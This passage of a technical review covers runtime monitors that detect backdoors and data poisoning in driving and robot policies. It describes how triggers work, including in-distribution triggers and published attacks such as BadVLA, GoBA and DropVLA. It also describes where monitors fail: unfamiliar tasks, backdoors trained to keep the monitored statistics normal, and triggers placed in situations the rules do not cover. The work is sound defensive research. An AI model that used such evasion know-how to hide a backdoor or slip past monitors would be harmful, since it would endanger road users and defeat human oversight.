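Engineers can shorten the worst-case delay by changing the order in which programs use the processor. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) tested this on a simulated Autoware workload with lidar data arriving at 10 Hz, which implies a deadline of 100 ms. Better scheduling kept the worst-case delay from the lidar to the collision check under 25 ms, a 63% improvement over the default, but the simulation leaves out much of what delays the software in a real car. *Toward the Right Analytical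 Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists tools that measure delays in Autoware, including one that reports missed deadlines as they happen, but concludes that no combination of current methods can fully guarantee the safety of the whole system.

The vehicle therefore needs a rule for a monitor that misses its deadline. Treating a late result as an alarm would cause false alarms whenever the computer is busy, but ignoring it would let an attack through if the trigger appeared during a slow cycle.

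### Checking a command before or after the car carries it out

Checking each command before the car carries it out adds the monitor's run time to every cycle, and nearly all of those cycles contain no attack. With a 50 ms check, a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 m farther before every reaction, including emergency stops unrelated to poisoning. The check may also not fit in the cycle. A 99 ms policy followed by a 50 ms check exceeds a 100 ms cycle, so the computer would have to check one command while computing the next. This restores the command rate but doesn't remove the added delay. The benefit of checking first is that the car never begins a poisoned swerve, if the monitor can detect it from a single command.

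Checking afterwards, in parallel with the driving, doesn't delay ordinary reactions, but it uses up the recovery margin. The sideways movement in the swerve example grows with the square of the delay. A correction that takes effect after 0.1 s limits it to 3 cm, and one after 0.3 s to 27 cm. Delaying the correction from 0.45 to 0.55 s adds 30 cm.

Checking a command before executing it helps much less in the pedestrian case. The poisoned command is to keep driving, and the car is already moving towards the person. Withholding the command doesn't stop the car, so the only remedy is to detect the problem sooner and brake.

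If a policy outputs a path, the car can follow the last path that passed the check while the monitor examines the new one. Alpamayo 1.5 plans 6.4 s ahead, so the car would usually have an approved path to follow, although that path would gradually go out of date. For most vehicles, it is probably sensible to run a very quick check on every command before execution and a slower, more thorough one in parallel.

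### When the monitor and the policy share a processor

A monitor that shares a processor with the driving policy can slow the policy down or have to wait for it to finish. Burruss, Ramakrishna and Dubey (2021), in *Deep-RBF Networks for Anomaly Detection in Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems*, timed a steering network at 65.4 ms and a separate monitor at 53 ms. Running both would take about 118 ms one after the other on a single processor, or about 65 ms in parallel on separate processors.

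Burruss and colleagues built one network that both steers and flags unusual inputs in 44 ms. This saves time but weakens security, because the policy and the monitor share weights and training data, so someone who poisons one may well poison the other.

Memory can run out before processing time does. According to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Alpamayo-R1 fills about 23.7 GB of graphics memory, which leaves almost no room for monitoring software on a 24 GB card. *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that another driving model, Orion, couldn't run alongside Autoware.Universe on a real vehicle until the researchers moved part of it to the main processor.

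The monitor also needs its own copy of the sensor data. On a small Jetson computer, He and Shi found that one common way of delivering camera images took an average of 3.4 ms to reach one program and 7.2 ms with ten programs receiving them. It also lost about 2% of the images. The monitor could therefore miss the frame containing the trigger even if the policy receives it, which matters when only three frames are available.

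Giving the policy priority doesn't solve the problem, because the monitor would then fall behind in the cycles that are already slow. A small processor reserved for the monitor is safer, if the monitor is light enough to run on it.

### Monitor run times against the budget

Few researchers publish run times for their monitors, and the available figures come from different tasks. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) reports the run time of a monitor that reads a robot-arm policy's internal activity and predicts whether the task will fail. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports the run time of a replanner, which searches for a safer action when a backdoor seems to be active, so that figure is part of *t*_decide. The last column compares each figure with the 0.35 s left in the swerve example.

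| Component | Task | Hardware | Run time | Share of 0.35 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure monitor, Jadhav and colleagues | Robot arm | One processor core of a Jetson Orin Nano | 2.18 ms median, 2.62 ms at the 99th percentile | 0.6% (median) |
| Backdoor replanner, Chen and colleagues | Simulated wireless network | Desktop with an RTX 4070 Ti | 26.1 ms average | 7% |
| Steering and monitoring in one network, Burruss and colleagues | Steering a 1/10-scale car | Desktop with four Titan Xp cards | 44 ms average | 13% |
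| Separate image monitor, Burruss and colleagues | Steering a 1/10-scale car | Desktop with four Titan Xp cards | 53 ms average | 15% |

All four would fit in the time available, but none of the figures comes from a full-size car, and hardware makes a large difference. The failure monitor takes 0.21 ms on a laptop and ten times as long on the Jetson. Alpamayo 1.5 runs about five times slower on a Jetson Thor than on a workstation card. If the separate image monitor slowed by the same factor, it would need 265 ms, or three-quarters of the available time.

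The replanner's run time also depends on the task. It simulates 50 steps for each decision in the wireless network but about 2,000 for a simulated humanoid robot. At the same speed per step, each decision for the humanoid would take about a second. Driving is probably closer to the humanoid task, because the planner has to follow a moving body over several steps.

The failure monitor can run quickly and still detect a problem late, because it produces a new score only when the robot's policy runs. That was every 0.5 s in the simulated tests and every 1.25 to 2.5 s in the recordings of real robots. At those intervals, the swerve could begin and pass its recovery deadline between two scores.

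## Watching the inputs and the network's internal activity

A monitor can look for a backdoor before the policy's command reaches the wheels. It can examine the sensor data, which may contain the trigger, or the activity inside the network, where the trigger takes effect. Engineers usually can't train it on examples of the attack, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The monitor therefore has to learn what ordinary driving looks like and raise an alarm when the data or activity departs from that.

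### How a monitor learns what is normal

A neural network processes each frame in layers of units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation. Engineers build an activation monitor as follows:

1. They run the policy on drives that they believe contain no trigger, and record the activations.
2. They work out the normal range of those activations.
3. They define a score for how far a frame departs from that range, and use other clean drives to choose a threshold.
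4. On the road, the monitor scores each new frame and flags it if the score exceeds the threshold.

An input monitor follows the same steps with images or other sensor readings. A common type, trained on normal camera images, compresses and redraws each new image. If the redrawn image differs greatly from the original, the original is probably unlike the training images.

One of the simplest activation scores comes from Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. For each neuron *i*, the monitor stores a lower limit *l*ᵢ, with 2% of the clean activations below it, and an upper limit *u*ᵢ, with 2% above it. The score *N* counts the neurons whose activation *a*ᵢ lies outside these limits:

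*N* = number of neurons with *a*ᵢ < *l*ᵢ or *a*ᵢ > *u*ᵢ

The monitor raises a flag if *N* exceeds a threshold τ. The invented numbers below illustrate the calculation for five neurons and τ = 2.

| Neuron | Lower limit | Upper limit | Ordinary frame | Suspicious frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | **0.7** | **0.8** |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | **−0.2** |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | **0.6** |
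| 5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| *N* | | | 1 | 3 |

The ordinary frame passes even though one neuron is outside its limits. Each neuron is outside its limits on about 4% of clean frames, so a network of 256 neurons would have about ten outside on average. The threshold has to be well above ten because neurons' activations often change together. Driving into a tunnel, for example, might put dozens of neurons outside their limits at once.

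### Early detectors for small and simulated cars

Burruss and colleagues built their combined steering network and monitor, known as Deep-RBF, around prototypes. The network converts a camera image *x* into a list of features *f*(*x*) and stores a prototype *W*ₖ for each of ten steering ranges, each 6° wide. It then calculates the squared distance to every prototype:

φₖ(*x*) = ‖*f*(*x*) − *W*ₖ‖²

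The nearest prototype determines the steering. If all of them are far away, the network rejects the image as unfamiliar and the car stops.

In the test on a 1/10-scale car, Burruss and colleagues tampered with the inputs to an unpoisoned network by laying black lines across the track. In 12 runs at 0.5 metres per second, the car with the detector stopped safely seven times, completed the track three times and left it twice. With an ordinary steering network, the car left the track in eight of 12 runs. The paper's results table appears to have the two networks' columns swapped, but its conclusion confirms that the detector kept the car on the track in ten runs.

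The detector initially rejected a quarter of the clean images. The researchers then used the scores of both clean and tampered images to set a threshold, which a defender who had never seen the attack couldn't do.

Their poisoning test used photographs of road signs and no vehicle. The backdoor made a classifier read any sign with a yellow note on it as an 80 km/h limit. When the attacker poisoned 35% of the relevant training data, the backdoor worked about 90% of the time in an ordinary classifier and hardly ever in the prototype network. At 70%, it worked in both. The prototype network could also identify the poisoned training images, so it may be more useful for cleaning a dataset than for raising alarms on the road.

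In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues profiled the activations of all the layers of a driving policy. The policy drove in a highway simulator, where it received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chose among five actions, such as "faster" or "lane left". The researchers trained 11 standard novelty detectors on 500 samples of normal driving, then altered the sensor readings to make the car brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. Eight of the detectors separated attacked from normal samples almost perfectly when the tampering was strongest. The researchers did not test a poisoned policy.

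The researchers also reported far fewer crashes with a detector set to flag 10% of normal samples. However, they ended each simulated drive, which could last up to 40 steps, at the first alarm. If false alarms at different steps were independent, about 98.5% (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) of ordinary drives that would otherwise last 40 steps would end early. Many crashes may have been avoided only because the drives were shorter.

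Later research on tampered inputs studied more realistic driving systems. *AD²* (2026) covers end-to-end driving networks in closed-loop tests and looks for inconsistencies across space and time. It acknowledges that an adaptive attacker could mount stronger attacks on such detectors, but suggests that those attacks may be impractical against a real-time system.

### Triggers that resemble ordinary data

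A backdoor trigger doesn't have to look out of place the way black lines on a track do. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) describes in-distribution triggers, which belong to the set of observations that an environment can produce. Two cars passing a vehicle at the same time is a trigger of this kind, while a recoloured pixel in the corner of a game screen lies outside that set. Ashcraft and Karra expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect because most detection methods look for anomalies.

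They demonstrated one in LavaWorld, a simple grid game in which an agent must reach a goal square through a gap in a wall of lava. Each level also contains a separate row of three lava squares. When that row forms a cross or a T with the wall, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 test games without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 with it. Every square in the pattern is ordinary lava, so a filter that examines squares one at a time would not detect the trigger.

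Vyas and colleagues tested this problem in the video game Breakout, using an existing filter that removes anything in a frame that doesn't fit the patterns of variation in clean frames. The filter erased one trigger, a white square in the corner of the screen, and the backdoored agent played well again. When the trigger was a missing tile in the wall of bricks, the filter left it in place and the agent kept playing badly. Gaps in the wall are common in normal play, so a filter based on clean frames is unlikely to remove one.

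This trigger doesn't strictly meet Ashcraft and Karra's definition, because Vyas and colleagues chose a gap that the game's rules would not produce in practice. The filter still missed it, so an attacker may only need to combine familiar elements in an unfamiliar way.

### Neuron activity in a grid world

The result in Breakout led Vyas and colleagues to look inside the network, though they did this in LavaWorld. They trained a clean agent and a backdoored one, and both succeeded in about 95% of games without the trigger. They then compared the activity of 256 neurons in the part of the network that chooses actions, using 3,682 samples with the goal in view and 3,219 with the trigger in view. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in the other. Some, but not all, of the neurons responded differently at the usual 5% significance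 level.

These differences are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they appear. A green goal and a cross of lava look different, so even a clean network would probably respond to them differently. The paper does not report how the clean agent's neurons reacted to the same cross, which would have helped show whether the backdoor caused the differences. With 256 separate tests, about 13 neurons would also pass the 5% significance level by chance.

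Vyas and colleagues set the detector's limits on neuron activity from 10,000 clean games, then counted how many neurons were outside them. The best version flagged 92% of games with the trigger and 3% of games without it. The paper is inconsistent about whether this version monitored 64 neurons or all 256.

The defender in this setting needs the network's weights and a clean environment to run it in, but doesn't need to know the trigger. However, the researchers tried 80 thresholds for each of nine pairs of limits and reported the best of the 720 combinations. Choosing the best one requires games in which the trigger appears, so a defender without them should expect a somewhat worse result.

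A count can also miss a backdoor that uses very few neurons. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that changes the weights after training to create a pathway of neurons. The pathway stays inactive on clean inputs and amplifies the trigger's signal from layer to layer. Those neurons would leave their normal range during an attack, but there might be too few to push the count over the threshold. A monitor that also recorded the furthest any single neuron moved outside its normal range would be more likely to detect the attack.

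*BehaviorGuard* (2026) points out that Vyas and colleagues' method detects backdoors but doesn't mitigate them. A vehicle would still need something else to take control after the alarm.

### How TrustVLA finds and removes a visual trigger

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, developed a monitor for vision-language-action models that can also repair the input. These models divide a camera image into small squares and represent each square as a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. TrustVLA applies the model's final output step to each token at every layer, which gives a score *z*ₖ for each of the *V* possible outputs. It then calculates the total evidence *E* and the uncertainty *U*:

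*E* = Σ exp(*z*ₖ)

*U* = *V* / (*E* + 2*V*)

In clean images, uncertainty varies across the scene. In the attacks that Fu and colleagues examined, the trigger made uncertainty low and nearly uniform in the later layers. They attribute this to the trigger adding the same strong signal to many tokens, which overwhelms the differences between objects.

For example, suppose *V* is 4 and three tokens have evidence of 4, 12 and 28, which gives uncertainties of 0.33, 0.20 and 0.11. If a trigger multiplies all the evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, and the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 0.22 to 0.07.

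TrustVLA combines five statistics into one score. They measure how low the uncertainty is, how much evidence has built up, and how unevenly uncertainty is spread across the image in the first layer. The monitor compares each statistic with its clean average and adds the results, using a threshold set only from clean runs.

If the score exceeds the threshold, TrustVLA searches for the part of the image responsible. It starts with tokens that receive more attention in the later layers than in the network as a whole. It hides small groups of them, covering at most 16 of the image's 256 squares, and recalculates the score each time. If hiding a group returns the score to normal, TrustVLA fills in that patch from its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the policy, whose weights never change. If no group works, TrustVLA reports a fail-safe condition. The published average run times imply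 that each search and repair takes roughly 0.4 s, slightly more than the 0.35 s left in the swerve example.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on OpenVLA, a robot policy, in a set of simulated robot-arm tasks called LIBERO. They used two published attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE, the second of which is designed to survive further training on clean data. Without a defence, the trigger made every attempt fail. They define attack success as the proportion of the policy's normal success that the trigger removes. Each success rate in the table comes from 500 runs.

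| Attack and task set | Clean success, no defence | Clean success, TrustVLA | Success with trigger, TrustVLA | Attack success, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, Spatial | 97.8% | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| BadVLA, Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 90.6% | 8.5% |
| BadVLA, Goal | 98.0% | 97.8% | 88.6% | 9.4% |
| BadVLA, LIBERO-10 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 84.0% | 9.5% |
| INFUSE, Spatial | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
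| INFUSE, Object | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 0.6% |
| INFUSE, Goal | 95.8% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 1.7% |
| INFUSE, LIBERO-10 | 92.6% | 92.4% | 86.6% | 6.3% |

The monitor flagged 3,989 of the 4,000 runs with a trigger and none of the 4,000 clean runs. Most of the remaining failures therefore happened after detection, when TrustVLA hid the wrong area or damaged a useful part of the image. Compressing the images or adding noise to them left attack success at 100%.

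The method needs access to the model's internal states and attention, along with some clean data, but it doesn't need examples of the trigger. In a separate test on saved data, it wrongly flagged 17% of clean samples after calibration on five examples and 2.5% after calibration on 40.

On a physical robot arm with a different policy, a purple block used as the trigger reduced success to 1 of 30 runs on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 and 24 successful runs, compared with 17 and 28 for the same backdoored policy without the trigger. Fu and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep the monitored statistics close to normal, and TrustVLA still flagged all 100 triggered runs, though that test covered only one task set and two training settings.

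Repairing images would be riskier on the road. If the trigger is a yellow rider, as in the forecast attack by Shuai and colleagues, a successful repair could erase the person the vehicle has to avoid. The vehicle could still use the alarm, but relying on the repaired image to keep driving would be unwise.

### Innocent scenes that look abnormal

The main objection to these monitors is that they measure unfamiliarity, and rare scenes are usually not attacks. A horse on a motorway may be farther from the training data than a trigger the attacker designed to look ordinary. Fu and colleagues got no false alarms in 40 runs with harmless white or grey patches added to the image, but they tested only one familiar task.

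*TMT* (2026) reports a harder test, also with simulated robot arms. The researchers fitted their own detector and ten others to clean runs of three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested them on the other seven. Besides BadVLA, they tested two other attacks: GoBA, in which a particular box makes the robot fetch it instead of the requested objects, and DropVLA, in which the word "carefully" and a red dot make the robot open its gripper. They then repeated the comparison with detectors fitted to clean runs of all ten tasks. The table gives the percentage of attacked runs detected, followed by the percentage of clean runs that triggered a false alarm. Random network distillation (RND) is a general novelty detector that monitors the robot's state.

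| Detector and tasks | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND, familiar | 99.2 / 3.4 | 85.8 / 3.4 | 60.0 / 4.4 |
| RND, unfamiliar | 1.4 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 30.4 |
| TrustVLA, familiar | 100 / 0.2 | 18.6 / 22.2 | 10.0 / 21.9 |
| TrustVLA, unfamiliar | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| TMT, familiar | 100 / 1.6 | 95.4 / 0.6 | 100 / 1.3 |
| TMT, unfamiliar | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 73.6 / 0.0 |

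The RND results support the objection. On GoBA, false alarms rose from 3.4% to 37.4% when the tasks were unfamiliar, and the detector missed almost every attack. TrustVLA's false alarms more than doubled on the same attack, but it had already missed most GoBA attacks on familiar tasks, so unfamiliarity explains only part of its failure. GoBA is a fair test because Fu and colleagues include physical objects among the triggers they aim to cover.

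The usual reply is that a monitor can separate attacks from innocent surprises by combining several signals. TMT combines two. Its token signal measures whether the tokens entering the network look normal, given those from the previous step. Its transition signal measures whether the tokens change normally from one layer to the next. TMT raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold.

On unfamiliar tasks, combining the signals worked no better than using the transition signal alone. Against GoBA, the transition signal alone detected 83.4% of attacks with 7.4% false alarms, while the token signal alone detected 0.6%. Using both caught no more attacks and raised false alarms to 8.6%, because either signal could set off the alarm. The combination did help on familiar tasks. Against DropVLA, it shortened the average detection delay from 9.5 runs of the policy with the token signal alone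 to 2.4.

Requiring both signals to agree can reduce false alarms, but it misses any attack that only one of them detects. Under that rule, TMT would have caught at most 0.6% of GoBA attacks on unfamiliar tasks, the share that its token signal detected. FIPER, another detector in the comparison, is designed to raise an alarm only when the robot's situation is unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain. The researchers ran only the half that measures unfamiliarity, so their results don't show how well the full method works. On the unfamiliar tasks, that half raised false alarms in fewer than 2% of clean runs, but it detected none of the BadVLA attacks, 5% of the GoBA attacks and 26% of the DropVLA attacks.

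The choice of signal therefore seems to matter more than the number of signals. TMT's result may arise because a new scene changes the information passing through the network, whereas a backdoor also changes how the layers process it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) also monitors changes from layer to layer, in models that match images with text or refuse harmful requests.

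TMT's figures probably overstate how well it would handle a first attack, because it chooses which pair of layers to monitor after its own scores have confirmed an activation on a familiar task. A fleet could learn from one such incident, but the first vehicle would have less protection. The researchers also adapted and ran the competing detectors themselves. On a physical robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA attack on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm, but RND did too, so that test was probably easier.

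### Access requirements and coverage

All five methods need access to the network's internals, so a manufacturer that buys a sealed component couldn't use them without the supplier's cooperation. The table lists the data each method used and whether its tests involved poisoning.

| Method | Access to the network | Clean data | Examples of the attack | Tested on poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | Weights and activations | 10,000 games | Used to select the best settings | Yes, in a grid game |
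| Fu and colleagues | Internal states and attention | Small calibration set | None | Yes, on robot arms |
| *TMT* | Internal states | Runs of three tasks in the main test | None for fitting, but one activation to choose the layers | Yes, on robot arms |
| Burruss and colleagues | Control over design and training | 4,200 training images for the car | Tampered images used to set the threshold | Only on road-sign images |
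| Pintor and colleagues | Activations | 500 samples | None | No, only tampered sensor readings |

Clean data is harder to guarantee than the table suggests. If a trigger occurs by chance during the calibration drives, the monitor may learn to treat it as normal. A few such frames would barely move a 2% limit, but even one could raise a threshold set at the highest clean score.

The next table shows whether each method could detect the attacks in the threat table. These entries are inferences from how the methods work, since none of these tests covered those attacks on a car. The activation profiles are those of Vyas and colleagues and Pintor and colleagues.

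| Attack family | Activation profiles | TrustVLA | TMT | Deep-RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of nearby traffic | Possible | Unlikely, no small patch to find | Possible | Unlikely |
| Corrupted forecast | Possible inside the world model | Possible if adapted, but repair is dangerous | Possible if adapted | Unlikely |
| Corrupted lane detection | Possible inside the lane detector | Possible if adapted | Possible if adapted | Unlikely |
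| Printed patch | Possible | Likely in a suitable model | Likely in a suitable model | Unlikely once the backdoor works |
| Backdoor in one subnetwork | Possible with a separate profile for each | Possible with separate calibration | Possible with separate training | Unlikely |
| Change of language | Possible in a language model | Unlikely | Possible | No, it reads only images |
| Poisoned low-level controller | No | No | No | No |

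Deep-RBF does poorly here because successful poisoning moves images with the trigger close to a prototype, so they no longer look unfamiliar. Keeping a separate profile for each subnetwork is practical only if there are few subnetworks. None of the methods covers PID or LQR controllers, which have no neurons to monitor.

*State Backdoor* reports that its attack survived image compression and a defence that directs the model's attention to meaningful parts of the image. Neither defence examines the robot's state, which contains the trigger. An input monitor for a vehicle would therefore have to cover speed, steering angle and other internal readings as well as the camera images.

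## Checking the vehicle's plans and motion

A monitor can also check whether an action is acceptable without determining its cause. For example, it could check the acceleration towards a slower car in the ring-road crash. This kind of check needs no access to the policy's network.

A monitor can check the policy's planned path or the vehicle's actual motion against fixed rules, a second planner's path, a physical model of the vehicle, or the next sensor readings. This works only if the attacker hasn't corrupted both of the things being compared.

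### A formula for the safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The rules define when a car is dangerously close to another and how it must respond. For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

*d*_min = max(0, *v*_r ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max))

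The rear car travels at speed *v*_r and the front car at *v*_f. The rear car takes a response time ρ to start braking and might accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b*_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *b*_max.

The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can, while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes as gently as the rule permits. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

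Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of ρ = 0.3 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the result is

*d*_min = 13.9 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² + 14.5²/8 − 13.9²/16 ≈ 18.5 m

If the car in front is stationary, the last term is zero and the safe gap grows to 30.5 m. The pedestrian in the earlier example was 30 m ahead, so a check that treated the pedestrian as a stationary car would immediately find the gap unsafe, regardless of why the policy kept driving. A system that reacts more slowly needs a larger gap. With Autoware's average latency of 522 ms and 0.2 s for the brakes, the safe gap between the two moving cars rises from 18.5 to about 28 m.

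When the gap becomes too small, RSS gives the rear car the response time ρ and then requires it to brake at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b*_max. They also extend the rules to sideways movement, pedestrians and places with limited visibility. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, a program for verifying proofs about moving systems.

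Hasuo explains how such rules can protect a vehicle whose policy is too complex to verify. A decision module lets the policy drive while the safety condition holds, and hands control to a simpler controller when the condition is about to fail. The safety proof depends only on the decision module and the simpler controller, so it would still hold with a poisoned policy, as long as the measurements in the formula were correct.

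An alarm from a strict RSS check is good evidence of danger but weak evidence of poisoning. In the ring-road crash scenario, the check would have overruled the clean policy as well as the poisoned one. At 4 m/s, the example values require a gap of at least 2.9 m behind a car that is no faster, and the vehicle's gap was just over 2 m when the trigger appeared, so it was already too close. The clean policy did brake, but at less than the required 4 m/s².

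A high value of *b*_max protects against harder braking by the car in front, but it requires larger gaps. At the extreme, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values.

Each driving situation also needs its own rule and proof. Hasuo suggests using whatever rules exist and letting the policy drive as well as it can in other situations. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker who knows the rules could choose a trigger in a situation the rules don't cover.

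### Predicting a planner's collisions

A distance check requires data on where other road users are and where they are going. With an end-to-end planner, the easiest source is the planner's own forecasts. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a distance check based on these forecasts on four planners, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. Most of the plans the check flagged led to collisions, but it missed 39% to 55% of the colliding plans, depending on the planner.

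They then built RiskMonitor, a small network that learns to predict when a planner's path will lead to a collision. The planners already use a collision loss during training, a penalty for planning a path too close to another road user. Xiong and colleagues trained the monitor as follows:

1. They froze the planner, so that its weights no longer changed, and ran it on 700 recorded scenes.
2. They calculated the collision loss of each plan from the recorded positions of the other road users. A plan counted as a collision if it came within 1 metre of anyone during the next 3 seconds.
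3. They saved the planner's tokens, the internal lists of numbers from which it produces its own path and its forecasts for other road users.
4. They trained the monitor to predict from the tokens whether the loss would be above zero. Because collisions were rare, they trained four copies on different sets of safe plans and averaged the results.

The version called RiskMonitor-T reads only the tokens. RiskMonitor-G also reads the distances between the planned path and each road user's forecast positions.

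The table compares the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen colliding plan than to a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Monitor | UniAD | VAD | GenAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of paths when parts of the planner are randomly switched off | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Collision probability calculated from the planner's forecasts | 76.0% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 76.2% |
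| Distance rule applied to the planner's forecasts | 78.6% | 71.6% | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Loss predictor that reads only the planner's own-path token | 81.0% | 77.0% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Distance rule applied by five retrained planners, which then vote | 81.5% | 70.0% | – | – |
| RiskMonitor-T | 82.4% | 85.1% | 87.3% | 87.6% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 90.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% |

RiskMonitor-G ranked plans best on all four planners. RiskMonitor-T's advantage is less certain, because its average precision did not differ significantly from that of the simple distance rule on any planner. Average precision is a measure that is more sensitive to false alarms when collisions are rare.

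Xiong and colleagues also ran UniAD in closed-loop tests, using only dangerous scenarios in a simulator that renders camera images from recorded scenes. The car braked to a standstill after an alarm. The collision rate fell from 63.9% without a monitor to 33.3% with the distance rule, 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T and 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G. When another vehicle approached head-on, RiskMonitor-T did best, with collisions in 43.6% of runs, compared with 55.6% for RiskMonitor-G and 81.6% for the distance rule. These tests cannot show how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. On recorded drives, the false alarm rates were too high for everyday use.

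None of the planners was poisoned. If a backdoor made a planner steer toward a car it still perceived correctly, RiskMonitor-G would probably detect the danger, because the planned path would overlap the car's forecast position. A backdoor that stopped the planner from perceiving the car would be harder to detect. In the tests on recorded drives, between 10.6% and 20.7% of collisions involved an object the planner had missed. For every planner, RiskMonitor-T caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others at a threshold that flagged 10% of safe plans.

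UniAD gives the monitor information only about the road users it tracks. Xiong and colleagues had to exclude 1,369 of 6,019 frames because UniAD was tracking no vehicles in them. A backdoor that made the tracker lose every vehicle could therefore leave the monitor with nothing to score. The training labels also depend on annotated positions, so a dishonest annotator who deleted a cyclist could train the monitor to treat driving through the cyclist's position as safe.

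### Comparison with a second planner

The monitor can compare the vehicle's plan with a second planner's where no fixed rule applies. The simplest measure is the distance between the two planned positions at the same future moment. In the pedestrian example, the car would travel 15.8 m in two seconds under a plan that brakes at 6 m/s², and 27.8 m under one that ignores the pedestrian. The monitor can calculate this 12 m difference as soon as it has both plans, before the car has covered much of the distance.

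Two good planners can also disagree by that much. One might overtake a parked van while the other waits behind it. Conversely, one path may hit a cyclist while another only a metre away misses. It is therefore better for the second planner to check the policy's path against its own view of the scene, and reject the path only if it predicts a collision or a broken rule.

The second planner also has to make different mistakes from the first. Xiong and colleagues retrained parts of UniAD and VAD five times each from different random starting points. The spread between the endpoints of the five paths predicted collisions only slightly better than chance, with AUROC scores of 59.9% for UniAD and 62.7% for VAD. Letting each version apply the distance rule and vote worked better, as the table shows. The five versions of each planner shared their perception networks and training data, so comparing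 more independent planners could still work.

Retraining on the same poisoned data would probably give all five versions the same backdoor, so they would agree on the dangerous path. A useful second planner needs separate training data and perception, and shouldn't start from the same pre-trained network. A hand-written planner may meet these conditions more easily than another large neural network. It might drive less smoothly, but it only has to recognise a dangerous path.

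### On-board checks by Waymo and NVIDIA

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a similar on-board check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every path its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The validation layer uses AI too, so its training data and updates also need protection from poisoning.

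The layer, which Waymo calls independent, may share some information with the driving model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a component called the World Decoder receives camera, lidar and radar information through a shared encoder and produces both the vehicle's paths and signals for validating them. If a backdoor made that encoder omit a cyclist, the path and the validation signals could both be wrong. Waymo doesn't say in either post whether the layer also receives sensor data directly or how many dangerous paths it stops.

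NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system, which runs its Alpamayo model, with a safety-certified system that has its own perception and planning. NVIDIA describes the second system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Poisoned training data for Alpamayo would not necessarily affect the second system, but the benefit depends on which system controls the car when they disagree.

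Both companies are describing their own products, so their accounts are better evidence of how the systems are designed than of how well they work. They do show that commercial engineering already includes onboard checks of learned planners. In its posts, Waymo presents the validation layer as protection against errors in the driving model and does not discuss poisoning.

### Comparison with a physical model

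A monitor can also check whether the vehicle moves as physics predicts. *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that uses this check to catch attackers who falsify sensor readings, for example by transmitting a fake GPS signal.

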